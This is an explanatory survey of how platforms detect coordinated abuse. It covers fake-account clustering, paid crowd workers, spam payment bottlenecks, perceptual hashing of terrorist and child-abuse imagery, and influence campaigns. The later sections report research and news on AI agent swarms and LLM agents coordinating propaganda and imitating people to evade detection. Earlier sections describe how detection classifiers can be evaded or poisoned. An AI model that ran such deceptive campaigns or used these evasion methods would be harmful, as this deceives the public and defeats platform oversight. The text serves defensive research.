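Two accounts with 20 actions each, of which 15 match, have 25 distinct actions between them, so their similarity is 15 ÷ 25, or 60%. SynchroTrap links every pair above a threshold and puts accounts in the same group if a chain of links connects them. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, too many to compare every pair, so the system compared only accounts that shared an object. Facebook also discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts, a cut-off it chose because its security team found that almost everyone in larger groups was malicious.

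In August 2013, SynchroTrap detected 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts, across five kinds of activity. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts in each kind were correctly flagged. Facebook's other defences had missed at least 70% of the accounts in each kind, although two of the five kinds previously had no dedicated defence. The share missed was highest for logins, at 552,000 of 564,000 accounts.

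Of the accounts the staff reviewed for installing rogue apps, only 29% were fake. Attackers had taken over another 43% through malware and 21% through social engineering, such as tricking the owner into giving up a password. A check that each account belonged to a real person would therefore have let most of them through. This is another obstacle to counting people by their accounts, besides those Douceur identified.

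Cao and colleagues argued that SynchroTrap limits the damage even from an attacker with unlimited accounts who spreads actions out over time. Accounts that share an object must keep sufficiently different schedules to avoid detection, and a week allows only a limited number of such schedules. The argument is correct, but with the paper's example values, a week divided into hours, the limit is more than 10⁴⁹ accounts for each object. In practice, the expense of working slowly from many addresses is what limits a patient attacker.

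After the first month, the number of accounts caught for page likes and Instagram follows fell and then settled at around 100,000 a week. Cao and colleagues suspected that attackers had run out of accounts or were lying low. The number would also fall if some attackers had learned to stay below the threshold, and a count of caught accounts can't rule that out.

Detection also depends on comparing the right things. People who split a task among accounts on an AI service might use different addresses, ask about different subjects, and have no deadline that forces them to act together.

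### Paid crowds

Accounts run by a paid crowd have less in common than accounts run from one place, because the workers are different people with their own computers and habits. In *Man vs. Machine*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2014) studied two Chinese websites where customers paid people to repost messages or follow accounts on Weibo, a network similar to Twitter. The websites published their job records to attract workers, and the researchers used these records to find 28,947 active accounts that had done at least one job.

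The accounts looked ordinary by the usual signs. More than 75% were at least a year old, and most had more followers than accounts they followed. But their posts drew few comments from other users, and the accounts posted less from phones and more often in quick bursts than ordinary users did. The researchers trained several classifiers on 35 such measures. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was 95% accurate overall and 99% accurate for "professionals" with more than 100 completed jobs, who made up 9% of the workers but did 90% of the work.

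The main tests used equal numbers of workers and ordinary users, which makes the results look better than they would in use. When tested on professional workers, the random forest wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary users and missed 1.1% of workers. If 1% of a network's accounts belonged to professionals, only about 45% of the accounts it flagged would be theirs. A stricter setting, which flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary users and missed 8% of workers, would raise that to about 90%.

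Wang and colleagues then simulated workers who adapt by making some of their measures match those of a typical user. The damage depended on how much the workers knew:

- If each worker knew the classifier perfectly and chose the best changes for their own account, altering one measure let 20% to 50% escape, depending on the classifier. Altering five let 99% escape. The random forest had originally caught about 97% of workers.
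- If all workers had to make the same changes, they needed to alter 15 measures for 99% to escape.
- If workers knew only how they differed from typical users, altering 15 measures let as many as 98% escape the weakest classifier. The classifiers that used decision trees held up better. When workers picked the 15 at random, fewer than 40% escaped.

The classifier for professionals was initially more accurate but easier to evade. It had learned to associate professionals with strongly suspicious behaviour, so a small shift towards normal behaviour was enough to avoid detection.

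These results are for a classifier that isn't retrained as the workers change their behaviour. When the researchers altered one group of related measures for every worker and retrained the classifiers on the new behaviour, error rates rose by at most about four percentage points. Corrupting the training data did more harm. Error rates could rise by more than 20 points if the websites added carefully chosen ordinary users to their job records, because the classifiers learned to treat normal behaviour as suspicious.

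The simulation represented adaptation by changing the data. No real workers changed their behavior, unlike in laboratory experiments where people try to get past a filter. The simulation also let workers alter one measure without affecting the rest. Workers can easily post more slowly, but some measures would be hard to change at all, such as how often strangers reply to an advertisement.

### Banks and phone numbers

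Spammers can replace a message or an account faster than they can replace a bank. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) discussed a study in which researchers bought medicines, software and imitation watches from websites advertised in spam, then checked which banks took the payments. They got bank details for 76 purchases, all handled by 13 banks. When they weighted the sellers by how much spam advertised them, three banks accounted for over 95% of the total.

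The bank that handled card payments was the hardest part of the business to replace. Spammers could buy domain names in bulk for less than a dollar each and choose among thousands of companies to host their websites, but arranging to take card payments through a new bank took days or weeks. Many sellers switched banks during the four months in which the researchers continued placing orders, but only one bank was new to the researchers' list. The researchers suggested that American banks refuse certain card payments to the listed banks, and thought such a list could be updated faster than sellers could find new banks.

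Virus Bulletin called the research valuable but thought some reports had gone too far in predicting the end of spam. Spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, and a significant part of spam doesn't sell anything directly. One bank's parent company, DnB Nord, confirmed that it had dropped the customer.

Fake accounts have a similar bottleneck in phone numbers, since most large platforms send a code by text message to each new user. Sellers keep thousands of SIM cards and charge a small fee to receive the code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of these fees for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

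| By country | Price | By platform, worldwide | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

At ten cents each, 1,000 verifications cost $100, and about 80% of the campaigns that SynchroTrap found in 2013 used fewer than 1,000 accounts. A working account costs more than the listed price, though. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. The cheaper numbers often come from companies that sell phone numbers in bulk to businesses, and many platforms now block those numbers. Numbers from an ordinary phone company's physical SIM cards are much harder to tell apart from those of normal customers.

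The differences between countries suggest that regulation can raise the price. University of Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. But a higher price in one country affects only buyers who need a number from that country. In the month before each of 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where other users can see the country of the phone number. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where most readers wouldn't notice that an account posting about an election was registered in another country. They interpret the increases as a sign of demand from political campaigns, but the price data don't identify the buyers.

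DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reported in August that openly fraudulent account markets had continued to expand since late 2024. It also noted that AI platforms, like most digital services, rely on email addresses for sign-up, and that these are easy to obtain fraudulently. By then, AI companies had found networks of fraudulent accounts among their customers.

### Spam written by AI

Language models let spammers vary a message without a template. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by April 2025 language models had written at least 51% of the spam in its dataset. The figure was about 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier. Senders used the models to polish their writing and to produce several versions of the same message.

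Barracuda, the security company that supplied the data, explains in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) that the emails dated from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers trained detectors to recognise AI writing by treating the oldest emails, from before AI writing tools were in wide use, as human-written. The 51% figure is therefore an estimate from another classifier, though Hao and colleagues used their most precise method and called the result conservative.

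The estimate gives the share of spam that AI wrote, but not how much of it reached anyone. It covers only emails already identified as unwanted or malicious, so it leaves out spam that nobody recognised. A filter that blocked all AI writing would also block legitimate mail, because many people use the same tools to write it. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, isn't worried about AI spam as long as it consists only of text.

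Whether rewording spam gets it past a filter probably depends on the filter. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier work in which filters based on keywords, fixed rules or sender reputation became much less accurate after a language model had reworded the mail. The paper tests newer filters on 3,300 real emails and 19,800 variants generated from them. Two large language models were good at recognising phishing, which is mail that tries to trick people into giving up passwords or money, even without examples to learn from. They had more trouble separating ordinary spam from legitimate mail, and their results changed with the technical details they received about each message. This makes sense because a reworded phishing email still has to ask for a password or money, but whether an advertisement is spam depends partly on whether the recipient wanted it, which the text may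 not reveal.

AI also weakens one of the assumptions behind Judo. Pitsillidis and colleagues thought that spammers could vary a message only so far before it stopped persuading people. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a model searched the web for information about each of 7,700 participants and wrote emails to suit them. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing, at minimal extra cost. The variation that makes copies harder to match also made these emails more effective.

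### Campaigns nobody found

Facebook could measure SynchroTrap's precision by having staff inspect some of the accounts it caught, but had no comparable way to measure recall, which requires knowing how many malicious accounts there were.

Comparing the accounts caught by two detection methods can sometimes give an estimate of one method's recall. SynchroTrap caught 253,000 accounts that Facebook's other defences had also caught. Facebook kept the total caught by those defences confidential, and Cao and colleagues say only that SynchroTrap caught "a fairly large portion" of it. If the total were, for example, 400,000, and the two methods were independent, SynchroTrap's recall would be about 63%. Even with the real total, the estimate would probably be too high, because an account careful enough to avoid one method is more likely than average to avoid the other, and accounts that avoid both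 don't appear in either count.

Some of the gaps are deliberate. A campaign of 150 accounts could match SynchroTrap's pattern perfectly and still be missing from the 1,156 campaigns, because Facebook discarded groups of that size to protect innocent users. Other gaps arise because some groups recruit privately. Wang and colleagues could identify paid workers only because the two websites advertised their jobs openly, and a group that recruited by private message would have left no such list. By late 2013, one of the websites had begun to let only verified active participants see its records.

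## Records of re-uploaded terrorist video and child abuse images

Judo could recognise spam it had never seen because a campaign's template limited what it could send. Pictures and videos have no template, but a copy is usually worth sharing only if it still looks or sounds something like the original. Social networks rely on that resemblance to find new copies of terrorist videos and child sexual abuse images.

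### From picture to fingerprint

A service that wants to block known pictures keeps a list of their perceptual hashes and compares the hash of every upload with it. A small change to a picture changes its hash only slightly, so the comparison can also find altered copies.

A simplified version shrinks the picture to a grid of 16 grey squares, then writes a string with a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. The distance between two pictures is the number of positions at which their strings differ. The service treats two pictures as the same if that distance is no greater than a threshold.

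| Picture | Fingerprint | Distance from the listed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Listed picture | 1100 1100 0011 0011 | 0 |
| Copy A | 1100 1100 0011 0111 | 1 |
| Copy B | 1101 1110 0011 0001 | 3 |
| Copy C | 1000 1101 0111 1010 | 5 |
| Holiday photograph | 1110 0100 0011 1010 | 4 |
| Photograph of a cat | 1010 0110 1011 0000 | 7 |

A threshold of 1 catches copy A, and a threshold of 3 catches copy B as well. To catch copy C, the service has to raise the threshold to 5, which also blocks the holiday photograph because it happens to be light and dark in similar places. If innocent pictures had random fingerprints, about 0.03% of them would match at a threshold of 1, 1.1% at 3 and 10.5% at 5.

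Real fingerprints have hundreds of bits, which makes accidental matches far rarer (laboratory tests have measured how often particular hashes fail). But a long list gives each innocent picture many chances to match. Suppose the chance of an accidental match with any given picture on the list is one in a trillion. If the list has ten million pictures, the chance that an innocent upload matches at least one of them is about one in 100,000, and a service that receives 100 million innocent pictures a day would flag about 1,000 of them.

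Perceptual hashing measures how similar two images look, not whether they show the same thing, according to *Perceptual hashing technology*, an overview from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. It may therefore match similar-looking pictures of different objects, and it won't match very different pictures of the same object. It also needs a database of content that somebody has already identified, so it can't recognise new content.

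### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Because the broadcast was the first copy of the video, Facebook had no fingerprint to compare it with. Its classifiers, which look for kinds of content instead of copies, didn't detect it. Rosen explained that they would have needed many examples of similar footage, which is rare, and would have had to distinguish such footage from live streams of video games. If they flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers might miss the real attack.

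Nobody reported the video until 12 minutes after the live broadcast ended. Facebook then gave accelerated review only to recent live videos reported for suicide, so this first report didn't get it. The video had about 4,000 views when Facebook removed it after a call from the police. By then a user of the online forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

Facebook hashed the original video of the New Zealand attack so that its systems would detect and remove similar videos automatically. In the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after people had posted them. Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, put the total at about 1.5 million. So about 20% of the copies Facebook found had got past the upload filter.

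The true share was probably higher, because the calculation leaves out copies that Facebook didn't find that day. If there were another 100,000 of those, the share would be 25%. People whose uploads failed may also have tried again, which would raise the number of blocked copies without reducing the number of people who succeeded. Some of the 300,000 may have gone up before Facebook had listed a fingerprint for that version, which would be a result of the list growing slowly rather than of poor matching. Facebook's totals for the day don't separate these two causes.

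The 1.5 million copies came in more than 800 visually distinct versions, an average of at most about 1,900 copies each. Some versions must have spread much more widely than others, but on average one fingerprint could stop many later uploads, which is probably why it was worth listing each new version as staff found it. In the spam example with ten slots, by contrast, hardly any message went out twice, so listing messages one by one would have achieved almost nothing.

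Facebook also began using an experimental system that compared soundtracks. It could identify some videos whose picture had changed too much for the visual system to recognise. A second kind of fingerprint is most useful when its misses correlate little with those of the first, and sound and picture can change independently. Facebook didn't publish how many copies the audio system caught.

Many people outside the organised group of re-uploaders also made altered copies, so the 800 versions are not a count of attempts to defeat the filter. Television channels and websites helped spread the footage by broadcasting it. Rosen contrasted this with official propaganda from groups such as ISIS, which a small set of followers passes around and mainstream media don't rebroadcast. Facebook's matching had worked well against that propaganda.

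Facebook banned every copy of the video, including excerpts in news reports, so its filter didn't need to distinguish between reasons for sharing it. Identifying the organised group would have been harder. Many copies showed the same browser toolbar as the copy posted on 8chan, which is good evidence that they came from the same recording. But the uploaders didn't have to know each other, since anyone could have downloaded the recording or received it from a friend. Rosen didn't say how many versions or copies came from the organised group, so the figures can't show how much its coordination helped.

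Facebook later raised its count to 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack, according to *Broken Promises* by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group. That total covers a longer period and may include more than copies of the video, so it doesn't give a better estimate of the share of copies the filter caught. The group still found copies on Facebook a year after the attack. Even so, a filter that stops four uploads in five greatly reduces how many people see a video by accident.

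### Lists that companies share

An uploader blocked on one service can try another, and if that service has no list of known versions, it has to find them all again. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs a shared database to avoid this. Sonderby wrote that after the Christchurch attack, Facebook used the database to share more than 800 distinct videos, along with web addresses where copies had appeared.

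Members contribute hashes with labels that describe the type of content and any terrorist organisation behind it. They don't share the content or any user data through the hashes. According to GIFCT, each member checks its own platform against the database and decides what to do about a match. A platform that allows news reports to show a clip can therefore use the same list as one that bans the clip, but it needs another way to tell news reports from other uses.

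In March 2023, according to GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023), the database covered about 280,000 distinct images, 90,000 distinct videos and 200 PDF texts. If it still held all the Christchurch versions, that one video accounted for almost 1% of the videos. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* (2025) puts the total for 2024 at 408,000 items, with 33 member companies. Seven more joined in 2025, among them TikTok and Anthropic, as GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) records. (This concerns terrorist content, and is separate from what AI companies tell one another about misuse of their models.)

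The list covers only what GIFCT's members have agreed to include. At first it covered images and videos from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list, which left out attackers who belonged to none of them. In 2019 GIFCT added footage that attackers film or stream of their own violence, and it has since added their manifestos and links to listed content. GIFCT says these additions are partly meant to address a bias in counterterrorism as a whole towards focusing on Islamist extremism.

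If one company wrongly adds an innocent video to the shared list, every member that automatically removes matches will remove it too. Members can record that they disagree with a label. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes outside recommendations for making the database more accurate and transparent, and GIFCT planned to carry them out during 2025.

### How much abuse material is a repeat

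Lists of known files are most valuable when people share the same files again and again. The best evidence that they do comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house to which US companies must report child sexual abuse material they become aware of. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives these figures:

| Files that companies reported in 2025 | Total | Unique | Repeats |
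|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 29.4 million | 48% | 52% |
| Videos | 26.3 million | 28% | 72% |

About 62% of the images and videos combined were repeats. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files NCMEC receives.

These percentages don't measure the share of abuse images that a matching filter would catch. A filter can't match the first copy of a new image, but an image that is unique among the year's reports may have been on a list of known files for a decade. NCMEC doesn't explain whether an edited copy counts as unique. A larger problem is that many companies find abuse material by comparing uploads with these lists, so known files are more likely to be reported. The share of repeats among all the material in circulation, including undiscovered material, could be considerably lower.

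Matching saves analysts a great deal of work. Once NCMEC's staff have labelled a file, its systems recognise later copies, so analysts don't have to look at them again. They can give more attention to newer images, in which a child may still be suffering abuse. The number of files a company blocks is therefore a misleading measure of success, because it could block most of the copies it receives and still miss the few images that call for the most urgent action.

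Each entry is reviewed at least three times before it is added to the list of hashes that NCMEC shares with companies. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send it reports, and some of those that don't receive its list may use different ones. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, maintains one such list. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, its assessors look at every item before its hash goes on the list. They added 317,101 images and videos in 2025, according to IWF's *Annual Report 2025*.

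### Images with no earlier copy

A newly generated AI image isn't on any list. IWF's figures for realistic AI-generated abuse material, including an estimate for images in 2024, are:

| Period | AI-generated images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not included in the count |

The video figures come from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, and the 2024 estimate is that report's two-year total minus the other numbers. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives the number of images for 2025, and Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the number for 2026.

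Videos increased sharply, but the total for images and videos together rose by only 14% in 2025, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of still images fell by about a third, so comparing the first half of 2026 with all of 2025 uses a low baseline for images, although 6,310 in six months is still a much faster rate than in 2024. IWF suggests that people making this material may have moved from images to video as better video models became freely available. It also warns that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

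AI-generated material remains a small part of what these organisations see. It made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. NCMEC's staff labelled about 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Even if all of them had arrived in 2025, they would have been less than 0.3% of that year's images and videos.

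That figure is a minimum, because an image is counted only if somebody recognises it as AI-generated, and IWF's analysts find that many AI-generated images now look like photographs. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that over the same three years, the companies that submitted the files marked only about 11,000 as AI-generated, although the reporting form has had an option for this since October 2023.

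NCMEC's count of reports connected with generative AI needs to be read with caution. It rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, but more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data for training AI models. Those reports were not about people generating images, and they contained nothing that investigators could act on. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives more than 400,000 reports for 2025, apparently excluding Amazon's. Only about 7,000 reports were in the category for users who had generated or possessed AI abuse material.

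Matching can still help after someone has found an AI-generated image, because adding its hash to a list can stop further copies. But each entry protects only against copies of that image. IWF added about 870 items a day to its list in 2025, and a person graded each one. A single computer that produced an image every ten seconds would make 8,640 a day. If people shared each of those images only a few times, listing one would prevent far fewer uploads than listing a version of the Christchurch video did.

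Offenders also use AI to alter existing abuse images. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 30,000 reports of users who uploaded a file and typed prompts to try to generate abuse material, and at least 145,000 more reports of people using AI on an abuse file without text prompts. If the uploaded file is already on a list, an AI company can block it before its model produces anything. If it isn't, or if the user supplies only words, the company needs a monitor that can assess the request or the finished picture. Facebook's classifiers had to assess the live broadcast in the same way, with too few earlier examples to learn from.

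## Influence campaigns: platform records and simulations with AI agents

Social networks chose to remove influence campaigns (organised attempts to sway public opinion) for deception about who was posting, because the campaigns consist largely of material that the networks' rules allow. A copy of the Christchurch video broke Facebook's rules no matter who uploaded it, but a meme that mocks a political party doesn't break them, and a filter that blocked the meme would also block everyone who shared it sincerely.

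### Deception instead of content

Meta, formerly Facebook, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that work together and mislead people about who runs them. It has reported publicly on such cases since 2017, according to its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). In one case described in the report, Meta removed 157 Facebook accounts in a network from China that targeted Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan. Its automated systems had detected many of the fake accounts.

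The rule applies even if every post is true, and it doesn't affect someone who lies under their own name. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) favours this approach because a company that judges behaviour doesn't have to decide what is true. The paper adds that professional fact-checkers are remarkably accurate, so the objection to companies judging truth is partly about who should have that power. The drawback is that usually only the company can see some of the best evidence, such as where an account's owner logs in.

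In August 2026, Meta removed a network of four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The operators used AI and shared anti-Republican memes. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta removes Iran-linked network that faked American personas* (2026), an advocacy group's summary of Meta's findings, adds that the accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They tagged journalists and politicians, and about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Many real Americans post similar memes, so the content alone would not have justified a ban.

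*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes what appears to be the same campaign. US intelligence, technology companies and security experts noticed the campaign, along with several others, and worked to find out who was behind it. The network had only 35 accounts, so it would have been difficult to detect automatically by size. SynchroTrap, for example, discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts.

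### Linking accounts by what they share

Outside researchers can look for coordinated accounts in public data. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* describes a general method, which starts from the assumption that unconnected people act fairly independently. If some accounts are surprisingly alike, they may be working together. The method has five main steps:

1. Choose a trace that a campaign's accounts might share, such as pictures, hashtags, retweets or posting times. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
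2. Link each account to the traces it has left, and give common traces less weight.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the least probable links, and treat each set of connected accounts as a group.
5. Inspect the groups by hand.

The weighting makes accounts that share only a popular post look much less similar. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 accounts retweet a film star's post, while several obscure posts get ten retweets each. A common scheme weights each post by the logarithm of the ratio of all accounts to those that shared it, which gives 0.7 for the film star's post and 6.9 for each obscure one. Suppose also that two accounts each retweet the film star's post and two obscure ones. If they have the film star's post and one obscure post in common, their similarity on the usual scale from 0 to 1 is 0.67 without the weights and 0.50 with them. If they have only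 the film star's post in common, the weights reduce their similarity from 0.33 to 0.005.

The researchers tried the method on five sets of Twitter data. In one, they compared the colours of pictures that 2,945 accounts had posted about the 2019 Hong Kong protests. This also matched copies that had been cropped or had their brightness changed. They kept the strongest 1% of links between accounts and found three suspicious groups, with 315 accounts in total. One group supported the protests and two opposed them. For three of the five datasets, the researchers also had scores for how automated the accounts looked. In two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts looked human, so a bot filter would have missed them.

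Keeping the strongest 1% of links will always keep some links, even if nobody is coordinating, because every dataset has a strongest 1%. For future work, the paper proposes shuffling the data at random many times to see how strong links become by chance. Two of its studies avoided the problem by choosing traces that accounts were unlikely to share by chance. One linked accounts only if they had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day.

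### A real movement with one message

The hashtag test's largest group on 22 October 2018 consisted of 404 accounts that had posted through an app called Backfire Trump. The app called for stricter gun control and tweeted at President Trump, on its users' behalf, whenever gun violence killed someone. The accounts were clearly coordinated, since the same software wrote their posts. But if each owner had chosen to install the app, the posts expressed real people's opinions, and hashtags alone aren't enough to determine whether the coordination was deceptive.

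An ordinary grass-roots campaign is even harder to tell from a fake one. Suppose a cycling club asks 500 members to post at six o'clock demanding a new bike lane, using the same text and the same five hashtags. The method would link all 500. Giving common traces less weight wouldn't help much, because a trace shared by 500 accounts is still rare on a large network. The researchers suggest adding posting times as a second trace to reduce false positives, but that wouldn't help either, because the cyclists share those too. A stricter threshold could even make matters worse by still flagging the cyclists while missing a fake campaign that had varied its posts.

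The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish malicious from benign coordination. Applying Meta's rule to the cyclists would require different evidence, such as whether one person runs many of the accounts or whether the members live where they claim. A coordination network is therefore useful for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it isn't enough to justify removing them.

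### Five predictions about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers writing in the journal *Science*, argue that AI will make such groups harder to find. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, pursue shared goals in varied words, adapt to responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They expect five capabilities to matter most:

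1. Agents coordinate with one another as events unfold, instead of following a fixed script.
2. They map social networks and enter particular communities with messages tailored to them.
3. They imitate people closely, with realistic portraits, local slang and irregular posting times.
4. They test many versions of a message and quickly spread the ones that work.
5. They are active around the clock, so they can stay in a community for a long time and gradually change its norms and language.

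The third capability most directly weakens existing detection. A matching filter relies on repeated text, and a coordination network relies on accounts that are improbably alike in some respect. If every agent writes its own posts at its own times, wording and timing both become less useful for detection. Some similarity in meaning is still likely to remain, because the agents have to promote the same cause, but the article reports no new experiment on how much.

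Parts of the argument rest on events that had happened by January 2026. Language models had changed people's deeply held beliefs in laboratory studies, and deepfakes had appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin group of websites, had copied articles across hundreds of domains, apparently so that AI companies would collect them as training data. But swarms that combine all five capabilities were still a forecast, and so was a single operator running thousands of AI personas. The authors also say that the harms to democracy depend on how platforms, governments and users respond.

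Their first proposed defence is continuous detection of improbable coordination, with public audits. This is essentially the coordination-network approach applied to live traffic. They expect attackers to respond by training swarms to imitate real grass-roots movements, so they aim to make manipulation more expensive and don't expect to prevent it completely. They also suggest testing detectors against simulated swarms, labelling suspicious posts for users who want labels, and cutting off advertising revenue from manipulated content. A network of independent groups, which they call an AI Influence Observatory, would collect and publish evidence.

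Stronger proof of identity would address the problem Douceur described, in which one participant poses as many. The authors consider it among the most promising measures but warn that millions of people lack identification, that dissidents may need anonymity, and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. They suggest letting people post anonymously after proving who they are. They also doubt that platforms will act voluntarily, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

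### Fifty agents on a simulated network

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would coordinate without detailed instructions. The researchers simulated a small version of Twitter with 50 agents, all running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators who had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, and half of these users held views opposed to the campaign.

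The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which other agents were on their team. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared strategy. The researchers ran each condition three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Measure | Goal only | Know teammates | Shared strategy | Ordinary agents |
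|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | not applicable |
| Share of possible links among operators that existed | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | not applicable |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in the posts that pairs of agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | not applicable |

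Orlando and colleagues emphasise that knowing their teammates made the operators coordinate almost as strongly as planning together did. This fits the second row, where planning together brought no further increase, but it fits the fourth row less well, where knowing teammates produced less than half of the total increase in overlap. The second row also had limited room to grow, because ten operators can have at most 90 links, counting each direction separately, and about 80 already existed in the second condition.

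The first column may matter more for detection. Operators who hadn't been told who their teammates were still sent 82% of their re-shares to one another, compared with about 18% if they had chosen at random among equally active agents. Their posts were also nearly as similar as those of operators who planned together, so shared instructions produced most of the resemblance without direct planning. For a monitor of AI agents, similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence that instances are in contact. Whether agents in a real system have coordinated without instructions is a separate question.

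The high similarity scores offer some hope to defenders. The researchers measured similarity in meaning rather than exact wording, so rewriting every post wouldn't necessarily hide the campaign. But the comparison favours the detector because all ten operators had the same task, while the ordinary agents had different profiles and opposing politics. A harder test would compare the operators with real supporters of the same candidate. The researchers also didn't ask the operators to avoid detection, and no moderator removed accounts during the simulation.

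The simulation also can't show how people would respond. The "ordinary users" who adopted the hashtag ran on the same model as the operators, so the result partly shows how Llama responds to its own writing. Orlando and colleagues add that using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it. They list the small network, single model, single hashtag and three repetitions as limitations. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results. That makes the small network less of a concern, but the larger run didn't test human responses either.

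### AI agents on real networks

By September 2026, there was evidence of AI agents running campaigns on real social networks. In the New York Times report, US officials and security researchers said groups in Iran, China and Israel had used hundreds of agents built on freely available Chinese models. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted from them with little human involvement. The officials attributed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to governments and two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

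In one of the Israeli campaigns, agents created thousands of accounts that joined discussions of the country's coming election, according to a US security official. Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. A detector that looks only for accounts pushing the same opinion could split such a campaign into two groups, or miss it. To link the accounts, it would need other evidence, such as when they were created or which posts they replied to.

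These campaigns came close to some of the *Science* predictions, but their automation was more advanced than their quality, and people with knowledge of them called them crude. Meta wrote that AI systems could now "produce, adapt, and distribute content" with minimal human intervention. Agents that test messages on an audience and revise a joint strategy would be a further step. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale (*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, 2026). They expected people and AI to run campaigns together first.

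Iran had already used a slower approach that suits such a mixture. The Record (2026), a cybersecurity news site, described an Instagram network whose invented experts and activists built relationships with Americans before bringing up politics. A second set of accounts amplified their posts. A filter that judged the early conversations separately might have found nothing political in them.

AI companies can also do less when operators run freely available models on their own computers. The developer can't read the operators' requests or the model's reasoning, and can't shut the agents down. That leaves only the social networks' filters and investigators, which have to work from the accounts' behaviour.

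### How many people campaigns reach

Many campaigns that companies have exposed reached few people. Meta found the 2025 network from China before it had built a real audience. The Russian Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter in 2016 is much better known, but Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite research which found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the agency's posts, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They respond that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI could remove some of the costs and delays that limit campaigns run by people.

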